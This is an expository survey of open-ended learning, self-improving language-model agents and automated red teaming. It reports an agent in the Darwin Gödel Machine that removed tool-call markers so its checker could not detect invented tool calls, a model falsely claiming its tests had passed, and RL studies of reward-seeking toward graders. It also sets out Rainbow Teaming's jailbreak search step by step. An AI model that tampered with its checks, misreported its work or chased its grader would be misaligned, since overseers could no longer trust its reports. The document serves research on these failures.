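POET, whose designers included Clune, Lehman and Stanley, was already evolving obstacle courses in 2019 and pairing each with its own agent. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current agents. It sometimes tests whether an agent from one course does better on another than that course's own agent and, if so, moves a copy there. An agent can therefore learn a skill on one course that later proves useful on another.

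*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) contrasts POET's population of specialists with ACCEL's single generalist. Training one agent takes much less computation, and ACCEL needs only one desktop graphics processor. It also avoids the need to choose among many agents at the end. POET's designers had to set the range of rewards that marked a course as neither too easy nor too hard, whereas regret can be used to find that range without specifying the scale of the rewards. However, a single network has to hold every skill at once, while a population can preserve an unusual skill until a course requires it.

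### From dungeons to generated playgrounds

In a maze, a researcher can see at once what went wrong, but an agent runs out of things to learn. The NetHack Learning Environment, which Heinrich Küttler, Rocktäschel and colleagues released in 2020, turned a dungeon game from the 1980s into a test bed. NetHack draws its world in text characters, generates a new dungeon for every game and ends the game for good when the hero dies. Winning takes tens of thousands of moves and a lot of knowledge about monsters and objects, which is one reason researchers later tried language models on it. The game's score is an obvious reward, but it has the same specification problem as giving a vacuum cleaner points for dirt, because a player can collect many points without getting much closer to winning.

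The full game of NetHack is too hard for many experiments. MiniHack, which followed in 2021, lets a researcher write a short description of a smaller task, such as crossing a river by pushing boulders into it, and builds the task from NetHack's parts. Researchers can then test one skill at a time and let a program vary the tasks.

DeepMind's XLand, also from 2021, is a simulated three-dimensional world. A program varies the terrain, the objects and the goals, which might be to hold a yellow ball or to stay out of an opponent's sight. The agent AdA trained in a later version with hidden rules, in which bringing two objects together might turn them into a third. It had several tries at each task and a memory that lasted from one try to the next, so a good strategy was to experiment first and use the results on later tries. DeepMind used PLR, among other methods, to select AdA's tasks.

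XLand builds its tasks entirely from parts that people made, which is partly why AdA's novelty levelled off. Jiang and colleagues saw a related limit in PLR. A completely faithful driving simulator would need realistic drivers, so anyone who built one would already have solved the problem it was meant to help with. One response is to learn the simulator from recordings.

### Genie's learned worlds

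A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next in an environment. Rocktäschel, Dennis, Clune and many colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published Genie, a model of this kind, in 2024. They trained it on videos of two-dimensional platform games, without any record of which buttons the players pressed. The model compared successive frames and sorted the changes between them into a small set of actions, such as moving right or jumping. A user could then give it a single picture, even a sketch, and choose an action after each frame, and Genie would predict the next one.

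Genie 2 turns one image into a three-dimensional world that a person or an AI agent can explore with a keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced it as a source of unlimited environments for training and evaluating agents. Genie 3, which followed in August 2025, needs only a text prompt, and a further prompt can change the world while someone is in it. The company tested its agent SIMA in these worlds by giving it goals to pursue. According to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Genie 3 supported only a few minutes of interaction, too little to be of much use to agents. The Decoder also reported that the range of actions was limited and that scenes with more than one agent were unreliable. In January 2026 Google opened Project Genie, a prototype for exploring such worlds, to US subscribers to its most expensive AI plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers,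 2026, *Project Genie*).

Google previewed Genie 4 on 28 October 2026, giving access only to selected testers. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that users can change the weather or add people by typing, and that the output now includes sound and dialogue. A separate language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, can break a complex event into smaller steps and monitor the scene to keep them on track. Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, though longer sessions can still produce visual inconsistencies. Gangwar describes this as double Genie 3's limit, which is hard to reconcile with the "few minutes" reported for Genie 3 in 2025 unless one figure refers to consistency and the other to session length.

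An agent can practise opening a door in two minutes, but not cooking a meal. Inconsistencies also matter more for an agent in training than for a person playing around. If a key disappears when the agent looks away, the agent may learn that keys are not worth remembering. It may also learn to exploit a mistake in the model's physics that does not exist outside the model.

Assigning rewards in a generated world is also difficult. Google said that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions. Something else has to judge whether the agent has succeeded, and in a new world this is likely to be another model that also makes mistakes. Regret is even harder to calculate because it depends on the best possible score, which no one has worked out for a newly generated world. PLR's score avoids this problem because it needs only the agent's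 own estimates and the rewards. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies PLR to generated levels of varying length.

### Minimax regret against the wrong goal

Researchers developed these methods to make agents learn faster and cope with more situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they also make agents pursue the right goal. In one example, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is almost always in the top left corner during training. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, and nobody will notice until the cheese is somewhere else. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike those it saw in training.

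The paper has only loose ties to DARK. It lists Hannah Erlebach's affiliation as UCL, without naming the lab, and Dennis, who led the work on PAIRED, is at Google DeepMind. The other five authors were at universities in Berkeley, Amsterdam, Oxford, Cambridge and Montreal. But Rocktäschel and his students helped develop the methods the paper tested, the modified PLR and ACCEL.

The theory begins with ordinary training, which maximizes average reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the cheese is away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it isn't, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops once the average reward is within some margin ε of the optimum, so it can produce this mouse if α is no larger than ε. If α is 0.001, for example, the mouse loses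 at most a thousandth of the maximum reward on average during training, but it may fail nearly every time after release if the cheese is never in the corner.

Minimax regret rules out this mouse, because a designer looking for high regret would move the cheese. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture of levels it meets later. If the agent sees only part of the level, or the designer is imperfect, a weaker bound still holds.

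Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three kinds of grid maze, varying α between 0 and 1. In the corner maze, mice trained with domain randomization learned to seek the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods learned the correct goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

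Researchers can calculate regret exactly in a grid maze, because a standard graph algorithm can find the best route, but elsewhere they have to estimate it. The study's estimate subtracts the agent's current average score on a level from the highest score it has achieved there. This failed badly in the third environment, where a mouse collects keys to open chests. In training there are usually 3 keys and 10 chests, so it pays to pick up every key. In the levels that matter there are 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time. The mouse has rarely done well in such a level, so its best past score is low and the estimated regret is low too. As a result, ACCEL missed the bad habit and did worse than random selection.

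The regret-based methods also need levels that separate the cheese from the corner. If the training levels include none, PLR cannot find one to replay. ACCEL can create one, but only if its edits include moving the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI will also make more capable designers, which would be better at finding such levels. That seems plausible, but better designers would do less to support another of the study's assumptions, that the reward is correct in the rare levels they find.

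### When varied training favours seeking reward

Other work suggests that varied training can encourage unwanted behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even if the developer wanted something else.

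Training on varied tasks could favor reward-seeking, a general habit of asking what the grader wants, over tricks that work on only one task. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training attempts. If all of them are on one task, a trick specific to that task and the general habit can each be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 tasks, each trick can be reinforced at most 10 times, while the general habit can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, gives a similar result. With enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

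A trait can also spread without earning anything itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, for a model choosing among answers, it is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)

where z is how much of the trait an answer has and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.8. The share that mentions the grader rises from 50% to 60%, and the covariance is 0.1. In the paper's toy experiment the reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait that was correlated with quality spread anyway, and one with a negative correlation declined. A trait that no available action displayed could not spread at all.

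The evidence from large models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and another authority, such as its users, liked something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model is weak evidence against the original result, though it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seekers. Both tests compared stages of training, not degrees of variety, so neither directly tests the December prediction.

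### Whether the findings conflict

The two results concern different failures, so the advice to search for unusual training levels does not contradict the warning about variety.

Minimax regret removes goals that make the agent lose reward in some level, such as going to the corner. A reward-seeking mouse loses no reward in any level, so the method does not remove its goal. As long as the reward is correct everywhere, this mouse behaves exactly like one that wants cheese, and the theorem about minimax regret holds for both.

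Regret-based training can teach an agent the wrong goal when the reward is wrong. Suppose the mouse's reward comes from a camera that recognises cheese, and one maze in ten thousand has a photograph of cheese near the start. The camera gives a reward for the photograph too. A mouse that walks past it to the real cheese gets its reward later and so, with discounting, gets less. Measured by the camera's reward, this mouse has high regret. Domain randomization would rarely produce such a maze, but a regret-based designer would collect them and train the mouse to run to photographs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases and leave the problem to future work.

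The maze experiments also could not have revealed the kind of reward-seeking that worries Apollo Research. A small network whose only input is a grid has no concept of a grader, so it would not develop reward-seeking for training to reinforce. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Removing the simple wrong goals could leave reward-seeking with fewer competitors in such a model, especially if the developer makes room for the extra variety by training less on each task.

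The quality of the reward in rare levels therefore matters more than the amount of variety. Regret-based search might also help developers find suspicious levels before training on them. A person cannot inspect a billion mazes, but could check the hundred with the highest regret and remove the photographs.

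## Language-model agents that improve themselves

Environment design changes an agent's tasks but leaves its learning method as its designers wrote it. A search can also change a language-model agent itself. The model is a huge file of numbers and is expensive to retrain. But much of the agent's behaviour depends on the instructions in its prompt and on the code, often called the scaffold, that connects the model to its tools. Language models are good at rewriting both because both are text.

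Most systems that do this run the same loop, which resembles ACCEL's:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier prompts, programs or agents.
2. Have a language model write a changed version of it.
3. Score the new version on a set of test problems.
4. Keep it or discard it, and start again.

Any program that runs this loop can improve something. Recursive self-improvement also requires the improved versions to get better at step 2.

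### Promptbreeder

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, evolved prompts for PaLM 2-L, a Google language model whose accuracy depended heavily on how a question was introduced. Rocktäschel was one of the five authors, all at Google DeepMind.

Promptbreeder evolves two kinds of text. A task-prompt goes in front of a question and might tell the model to show its working. A mutation-prompt tells the model how to rewrite a task-prompt. If P is a task-prompt, M a mutation-prompt and + means joining two pieces of text, then the new task-prompt is

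P′ = LLM(M + P)

The mutation-prompts change in the same way:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

where H is the instruction "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The system therefore improves its prompts and also its instructions for improving prompts.

The population has 50 members, each with two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt. The program draws two members, tests each on 100 training questions and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. One of its nine ways of mutating a member starts from a correct solution and asks the model what instruction could have led to it. A typical run lasts 20 to 30 generations, or 100,000 to 150,000 attempted questions, each with two calls to the model.

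On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best evolved prompt scored 83.9%. With the same model, the strongest hand-written strategy scored 60.5%, and another automatic method, which used a single fixed mutation-prompt, scored 80.2%. The winning prompt was the word "SOLUTION", which few people would have thought to try. On a hate speech test, evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a plain request to classify the text.

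Fernando and colleagues tested the system's parts by removing them one at a time in smaller runs. Removing any of the self-referential parts usually hurt performance. The initial variety of task-prompts helped most, more than the later evolution of mutation-prompts. In a harder version of the hate speech test, the model's only description of the task was "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%, compared with 64.6% without the step that works backwards from correct solutions. Another stripped-down version scored 68.7%, and restoring the evolution of mutation-prompts added less than two points.

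Promptbreeder cannot change H, so someone outside the system still decides how it improves the prompts it uses to improve other prompts. It also cannot change the model, the competition between members, the scoring, or the order in which it applies the two task-prompts.

### AIDE

AIDE, which former DARK members built at the company Weco AI, searches for machine-learning programs. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe the method. (This is Zhengyao Jiang, not the Jiang who led the work on PLR.)

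To predict how many bicycles people will rent each hour, for example, the language model first drafts several complete programs. AIDE runs them, scores their predictions and stores each program as a node in a tree. It then follows a fixed rule to choose the next step. If a program crashed, the model tries to repair it, up to a limit. Otherwise, the model usually makes only one change to the best working program, such as a different optimizer, so that the next score shows the effect of that change. The model's prompt contains a short summary of earlier attempts because the whole history would eventually be too long to fit.

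OpenAI tested AIDE on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models. With OpenAI's model o1-preview, AIDE did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of them. With GPT-4o it did so in 8.7%, about twice as many as OpenHands, a more general agent, did with the same model. On an easier subset, o1-preview earned medals in 7.6% of competitions by itself and in 36.4% with AIDE. Part of that gain comes from AIDE refining its programs for the full 24 hours, while some other agents stopped early. On Weco's own Kaggle tasks, most AIDE runs cost less than $1.50 in GPT-4 Turbo usage at early 2024 prices.

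METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave AIDE seven harder tasks from AI research. AIDE was ahead of human experts for the first six hours, then fell behind. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to AIDE's rule of nearly always building on the best program so far, which can leave the search in a dead end. In one task, AIDE kept applying similar small patches when it needed a new strategy. Novelty search was a response to the same weakness.

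AIDE improves machine-learning code, but it does not improve itself, because it cannot change its own model, prompts or search rule. It is relevant here because AI systems consist largely of machine-learning code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test on programming problems. Clune was one of the senior authors. The work came from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, not from DARK.

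The search starts with one simple agent. It consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. In each round the program chooses parents from the archive, giving every agent the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of problems the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the problems and already has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one.

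A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a problem the parent failed to solve and suggests one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive and takes more tests. Only about half of the new agents in the main experiment could still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample from SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves tools for editing selected lines and learned to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

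Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The Polyglot scores below come from a smaller set of problems, which is why the full system's score is higher than 30.7%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

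The version in which the first agent writes every change best shows the effect of recursion, because the agent making the changes never improves. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 points on Polyglot, so a search with a fixed editor was enough for more than half of the progress. The rest may come from agents that had become better at editing themselves, although the full SWE-bench run also cost more than twice as much.

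The archive made an even larger difference. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, which makes them stepping stones in Stanley and Lehman's sense.

The evolved SWE-bench agent also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model it had not evolved with, solving 59.5% of the problems compared with 19.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, the agent evolved with o3-mini scored only about one point higher than the original when either of two Claude models was used. The original agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly more than the evolved agent with o3-mini. Switching models therefore helped as much as 80 rounds of rewriting the code, but the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its model.

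It also cannot change its tests, its archive or its rule for choosing parents. Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Hyperagents* made the procedure for self-modification editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is (covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026), which is sensible if agents that program well do not always produce descendants that do.

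### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also gave the system a goal other than programming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had run none, and the researchers wanted an agent that did not do this. Their code put special markers in the record whenever the agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own writing, a checking program counted this as an invented tool call and lowered the score.

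One agent reached the maximum score after two modifications by removing the markers from the record, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checking program then found no markers and reported no invented tool calls, but the original problem remained.

The score did not reveal the cheating, since this agent scored higher than one that had partly solved the problem honestly. The evidence was in the code, where Zhang and colleagues could point to the edit that had removed the markers because the archive links every agent to its parent.

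The researchers had already hidden the checking program from the agents, because this kind of cheating happened more often when agents could see the program. But the checker relied on a record produced by code the agents could still edit, so hiding the checker was not enough. The researchers suggested exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

The researchers read logs and code changes from the main experiments and found no sign that agents had memorised test answers. A few people can do that for 80 agents, but it becomes much harder when a search produces thousands, or when the changes are too complicated to understand by reading them.

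### BALROG

Programming benchmarks are a poor test of whether an agent can explore an unfamiliar place or stick to a plan for thousands of steps. DARK's benchmark for these abilities is BALROG, which Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) assembled from six existing games. In BabyAI, the easiest, the agent follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball". TextWorld is a text adventure, Crafter is a survival game, and Baba Is AI is a puzzle game in which the player can rewrite the rules. MiniHack and NetHack are the hardest.

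In the standard test, a model reads a description of its surroundings and its recent history, then names its next action. Every game has a score from 0 to 100. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, three of the games give credit only for finishing a task, while Crafter and TextWorld also reward partial progress. In NetHack, the score depends on how deep into the dungeon the hero gets and how much experience the hero gains.

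At launch in November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 32.6%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 32.3%. The best score on NetHack was 1.5%, from o1-preview. Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. GPT-4o often died after eating rotten food, although when asked, it correctly said that such food was very dangerous. GPT-4o did worse when it was shown a picture of the game as well as a description.

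The tools available to a model greatly affect its NetHack results. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), GPT-5 made 4.64% progress, at about $6 a game, when it could call ready-made code for common manoeuvres. When it had to choose every basic action itself, it made 1.78% progress and each game cost about $50.

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that it won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, and he believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The 1.5% from 2024 therefore doesn't show what such agents can do now. However, the win is not directly comparable to a BALROG score, because Astra kept notes in files and could consult the game's source code, neither of which the standard test allows, and because BALROG averages many games instead of counting the best one.

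The way Astra won is also relevant to self-improvement, because it built its own scaffold. In January, Kenny had thought that a model would need a carefully handmade one, but by September he had written none of the code. Astra used one capable model that made its own tools and tried again, without an archive or a population of rivals.

Newer rankings show how quickly the leading models change. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) compares 39 models on a set of games and puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with an Elo rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. GPT-5.5, which led the first group of models tested, is now fifth. Elo ratings compare players with one another, so they do not measure how far the models have moved beyond BALROG's 32.6%.

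### AI research as a benchmark

Researchers linked to the lab have also tested whether agents can do AI research. Roberta Raileanu worked on two benchmarks for this in 2025. *MLGym* set agents 13 research tasks, and the best models of the time improved on the starting programs mostly by finding better settings rather than new ideas. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* used the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Agents had to reproduce improvements that people had already made, and they struggled even with detailed hints.

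By May 2026, agents were also setting records. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the commercial coding agents Codex and Claude Code worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They could change the optimizer and a few settings but not the rest of the program. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. This 2% improvement took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips.

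Recursive, a company that some of the lab's people joined, published its first results on 11 June 2026. According to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next. It pursues many lines of research in parallel, combines the promising ones and checks for reward hacking before it accepts a result.

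The first test was to train the best possible language model in five minutes on a single chip. The measure is bits per byte, roughly how much information the model needs to reconstruct each byte of text, so lower is better. The previous record came from a community of several dozen people and hundreds of agents. Their solution scored 0.9372 after Recursive removed some minor reward hacks, and Recursive's own system reached 0.9109. The system also beat the community's score when it started from a deliberately basic program, reaching 0.9344. Recursive says this does not prove the system discovered its methods independently, because the underlying models may already have learned the community's methods.

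On the nanoGPT speedrun, the system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. The third test was on GPU kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips. Across 235 kernels, the average score rose from 0.699 to 0.754, closing 18% of the gap to 1.0, an estimate of the best the hardware can do. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) treats kernels as a concrete bottleneck, so automating this work could speed up AI development considerably.

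Automatic tuning of machine-learning systems, known as AutoML, is much older than these agents. The five-minute test comes from Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, which some critics compared to AutoML. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy called the older search for neural network designs "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from its experiments and can use the internet. He has a point that his agent can make a wider range of changes, but both approaches need a person to choose the measure of success. Recursive says it picked its benchmarks partly because they have clear measures and give quick feedback.

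### From faster components to recursive self-improvement

None of Recursive's three results is recursive self-improvement. A language model that trains for five minutes on one chip is far too small to do the research that improved it. An improvement like this becomes recursive only if the new methods also work for the large models that run the research system, and those models then find further improvements more easily. Faster kernels are the most likely of the three to feed back in this way, because large models run on similar chips.

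Even a complete feedback loop may lead to little. Suppose the first round of self-improvement brings a gain of g and each later round brings r times the gain of the one before. If r is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed

g + gr + gr² + … = g/(1 − r)

If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before it (r = 0.5), the system levels off after gaining 20 points. Its improvement speeds up only if r is greater than 1, so that each gain is larger than the last. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot show which case applies in general, because its benchmark stops at 100% and its underlying model never changes.

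A narrow improvement also leaves the rest of the work as slow as before. If agents do half of a research project ten times faster and people do the other half at the old speed, the project takes 55% of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up the automated half further could never make the project more than twice as fast.

OpenAI's figures also show uneven progress. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers still relied on them heavily, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

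METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the whole loop, because it covers how fast a company's models are improving. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. If so, Anthropic's models are already helping to speed up the development of better successors, although people still work alongside them.

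This is stronger evidence of recursive self-improvement than any of the benchmark results, but it compares only two periods and cannot show whether the next doubling will be easier or harder. Anthropic was more cautious about its current models, saying in a November securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from METR's report because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

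## Safety methods from the lab: automated red teaming, debate and studies of fine-tuning

Developers can also use the loop that improves a language-model agent to look for a model's faults. The search then keeps the inputs that make the model misbehave, rather than the agents that solve the most problems, and developers can train the model to handle those inputs. Red teaming is the deliberate search for such inputs. Red teaming by hand is slow, and earlier automatic methods had to trade success against variety, so they tended to find many versions of the same attack.

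### Rainbow Teaming

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) treated red teaming as quality-diversity search. Mikayel Samvelyan (Meta and UCL), Sharath Chandra Raparthy (Meta) and Andrei Lupu (Meta and Oxford) share first authorship. Among the other authors, Rocktäschel and Parker-Holder were at UCL, Raileanu was at both Meta and UCL, and the rest were at Meta or Oxford.

The method builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune published in 2015. Its archive is a grid, with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of request along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, the most effective one found so far for that combination. One round goes like this:

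1. The program picks a prompt from the archive at random. It then picks a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new cell's risk and once to fit its style.
3. The program throws the new prompt away if it is too similar to its parent, which happens about a quarter of the time.
4. The target, which is the model under test, answers the new prompt.
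5. Another model, the judge, compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that led to the more harmful answer gets the cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 70B as both mutator and judge. A run of 2,000 rounds typically took about two days.

At the end of a run, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and from Llama 3-Instruct 8B, as judged by GPT-4. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Adapting prompts for one kind of risk evidently helps the search find prompts for other kinds.

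On average, the prompts worked about half as well against models the search had not targeted, but results varied widely. When scored by Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, 66% of the prompts found against Llama 3 also worked on the much larger GPT-4o, but only 1% of those found against Mistral worked on Llama 2. An archive built against a weak model may therefore be a poor test of a stronger one.

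The researchers then used the prompts to make a model more resistant to attack. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which produced 1,500 prompts, then trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them and kept 300 for testing. The attack success rate on the 300 test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. Refusing every request would also lower this rate, but the trained model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, and its helpfulness score barely changed.

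The 300 test prompts came from the same search, against the same model, as the 1,200 training prompts, so the 0.3% success rate understates how vulnerable the model still was. When the researchers reran the whole search on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. That is much lower than the original 92% and probably closer to what a developer should expect, since real attackers also try again after a fix. The training also cut the success rate of PAIR, another automatic attack method, from 14% to zero on a separate set of harmful requests.

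### Dependence on the judge

A new prompt can replace the one in an occupied cell only if the judge prefers the answer it produces, so the judge's mistakes affect which prompts the archive keeps. Samvelyan and colleagues tried replacing the judge with the score from Llama Guard. The resulting prompts succeeded more often according to Llama Guard but less often according to GPT-4, and they looked worse to the researchers. This is reward hacking by a search instead of by an agent. The score also had a maximum of 1, so a prompt that reached it could never be replaced, whereas a judge that only compares two answers has no maximum score.

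Comparison does not help with harm the judge cannot recognise, because a prompt that exposes such harm will lose to a cruder one. For ordinary unsafe content, models seem to recognise harm about as well as people do. Four of the researchers rated 100 answers. They agreed with one another 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time.

Harm that takes expertise to recognise may be different. In a separate experiment on cybersecurity, the automatic check counted every prompt in the archive as a success against all four target models, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%. Accepting too many prompts wastes effort but is fairly easy to discover by looking at the archive, whereas prompts the judge wrongly rejected can't be found that way.

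### Whether a fixed grid is open-ended

A full grid can also be less varied than it seems. When the researchers turned off the similarity check in step 3, the success rate rose to 99%, because the search reused its most effective prompts, with few changes, in many cells. A measure of the overlap between prompts nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79.

Samvelyan and colleagues call Rainbow Teaming open-ended and cite the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which Rocktäschel and Parker-Holder helped to write. The label fits early in a run. The prompts surprise an observer, and since each is a rewrite of an earlier one, studying the archive helps to predict what comes next. But the target doesn't change during a run and the grid has only 100 cells, so the prompts should eventually stop being surprising. By the standard Hughes and colleagues applied to AdA and POET, Rainbow Teaming is at most finitely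 open-ended.

Alternating the search with rounds of training would keep it producing new attacks for longer, because each repaired model would need new ones, and oversight would adapt along with the system. The researchers expect more rounds to make models even more robust. But every attack would still belong to one of the same 100 combinations of categories. The researchers list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that a later version could discover categories automatically.

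This matters for safety because testers can fill in the whole grid without learning whether its list of risks was complete. Fixed categories can also become less useful once people know them. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming practice, red teamers said that defence teams who knew the categories in advance strengthened their systems against those patterns, so tests based on them had less impact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework only 10% for internal open-ended red teaming because its testers looked for problems within predetermined categories rather than for new kinds of risk.

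Recursive has since cited Rainbow Teaming as a safety method, and other researchers have extended it, mostly keeping its grid. *RainbowPlus* (2025) reports higher success rates and less computation than existing methods. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) applies the idea to agents, using 108 combinations of nine risks and twelve strategies. *CART* (2026) pairs risks with the abilities a model uses and looks for little-tested combinations. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) reconsiders what diversity should mean and trains attacker models to be varied and effective.

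According to *AutoPI* (2026), Google's red teaming of Gemini 4 rewards techniques for being new. This sounds closer to novelty search than to filling a fixed grid. But Google hasn't published a list of strategies or any coverage figures. With a fixed grid, an outsider can ask how many of the 100 cells a developer has filled. A search whose categories emerge as it runs has no obvious equivalent measure.

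### Debate about a story the judge has not read

Rainbow Teaming needs a judge that can recognise harmful answers, but some of a model's work, such as a new proof or a large program, may be too difficult for the judge to assess. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for supervision that still works as AI becomes more capable than its supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to achieve this. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite conclusions in front of a weaker judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

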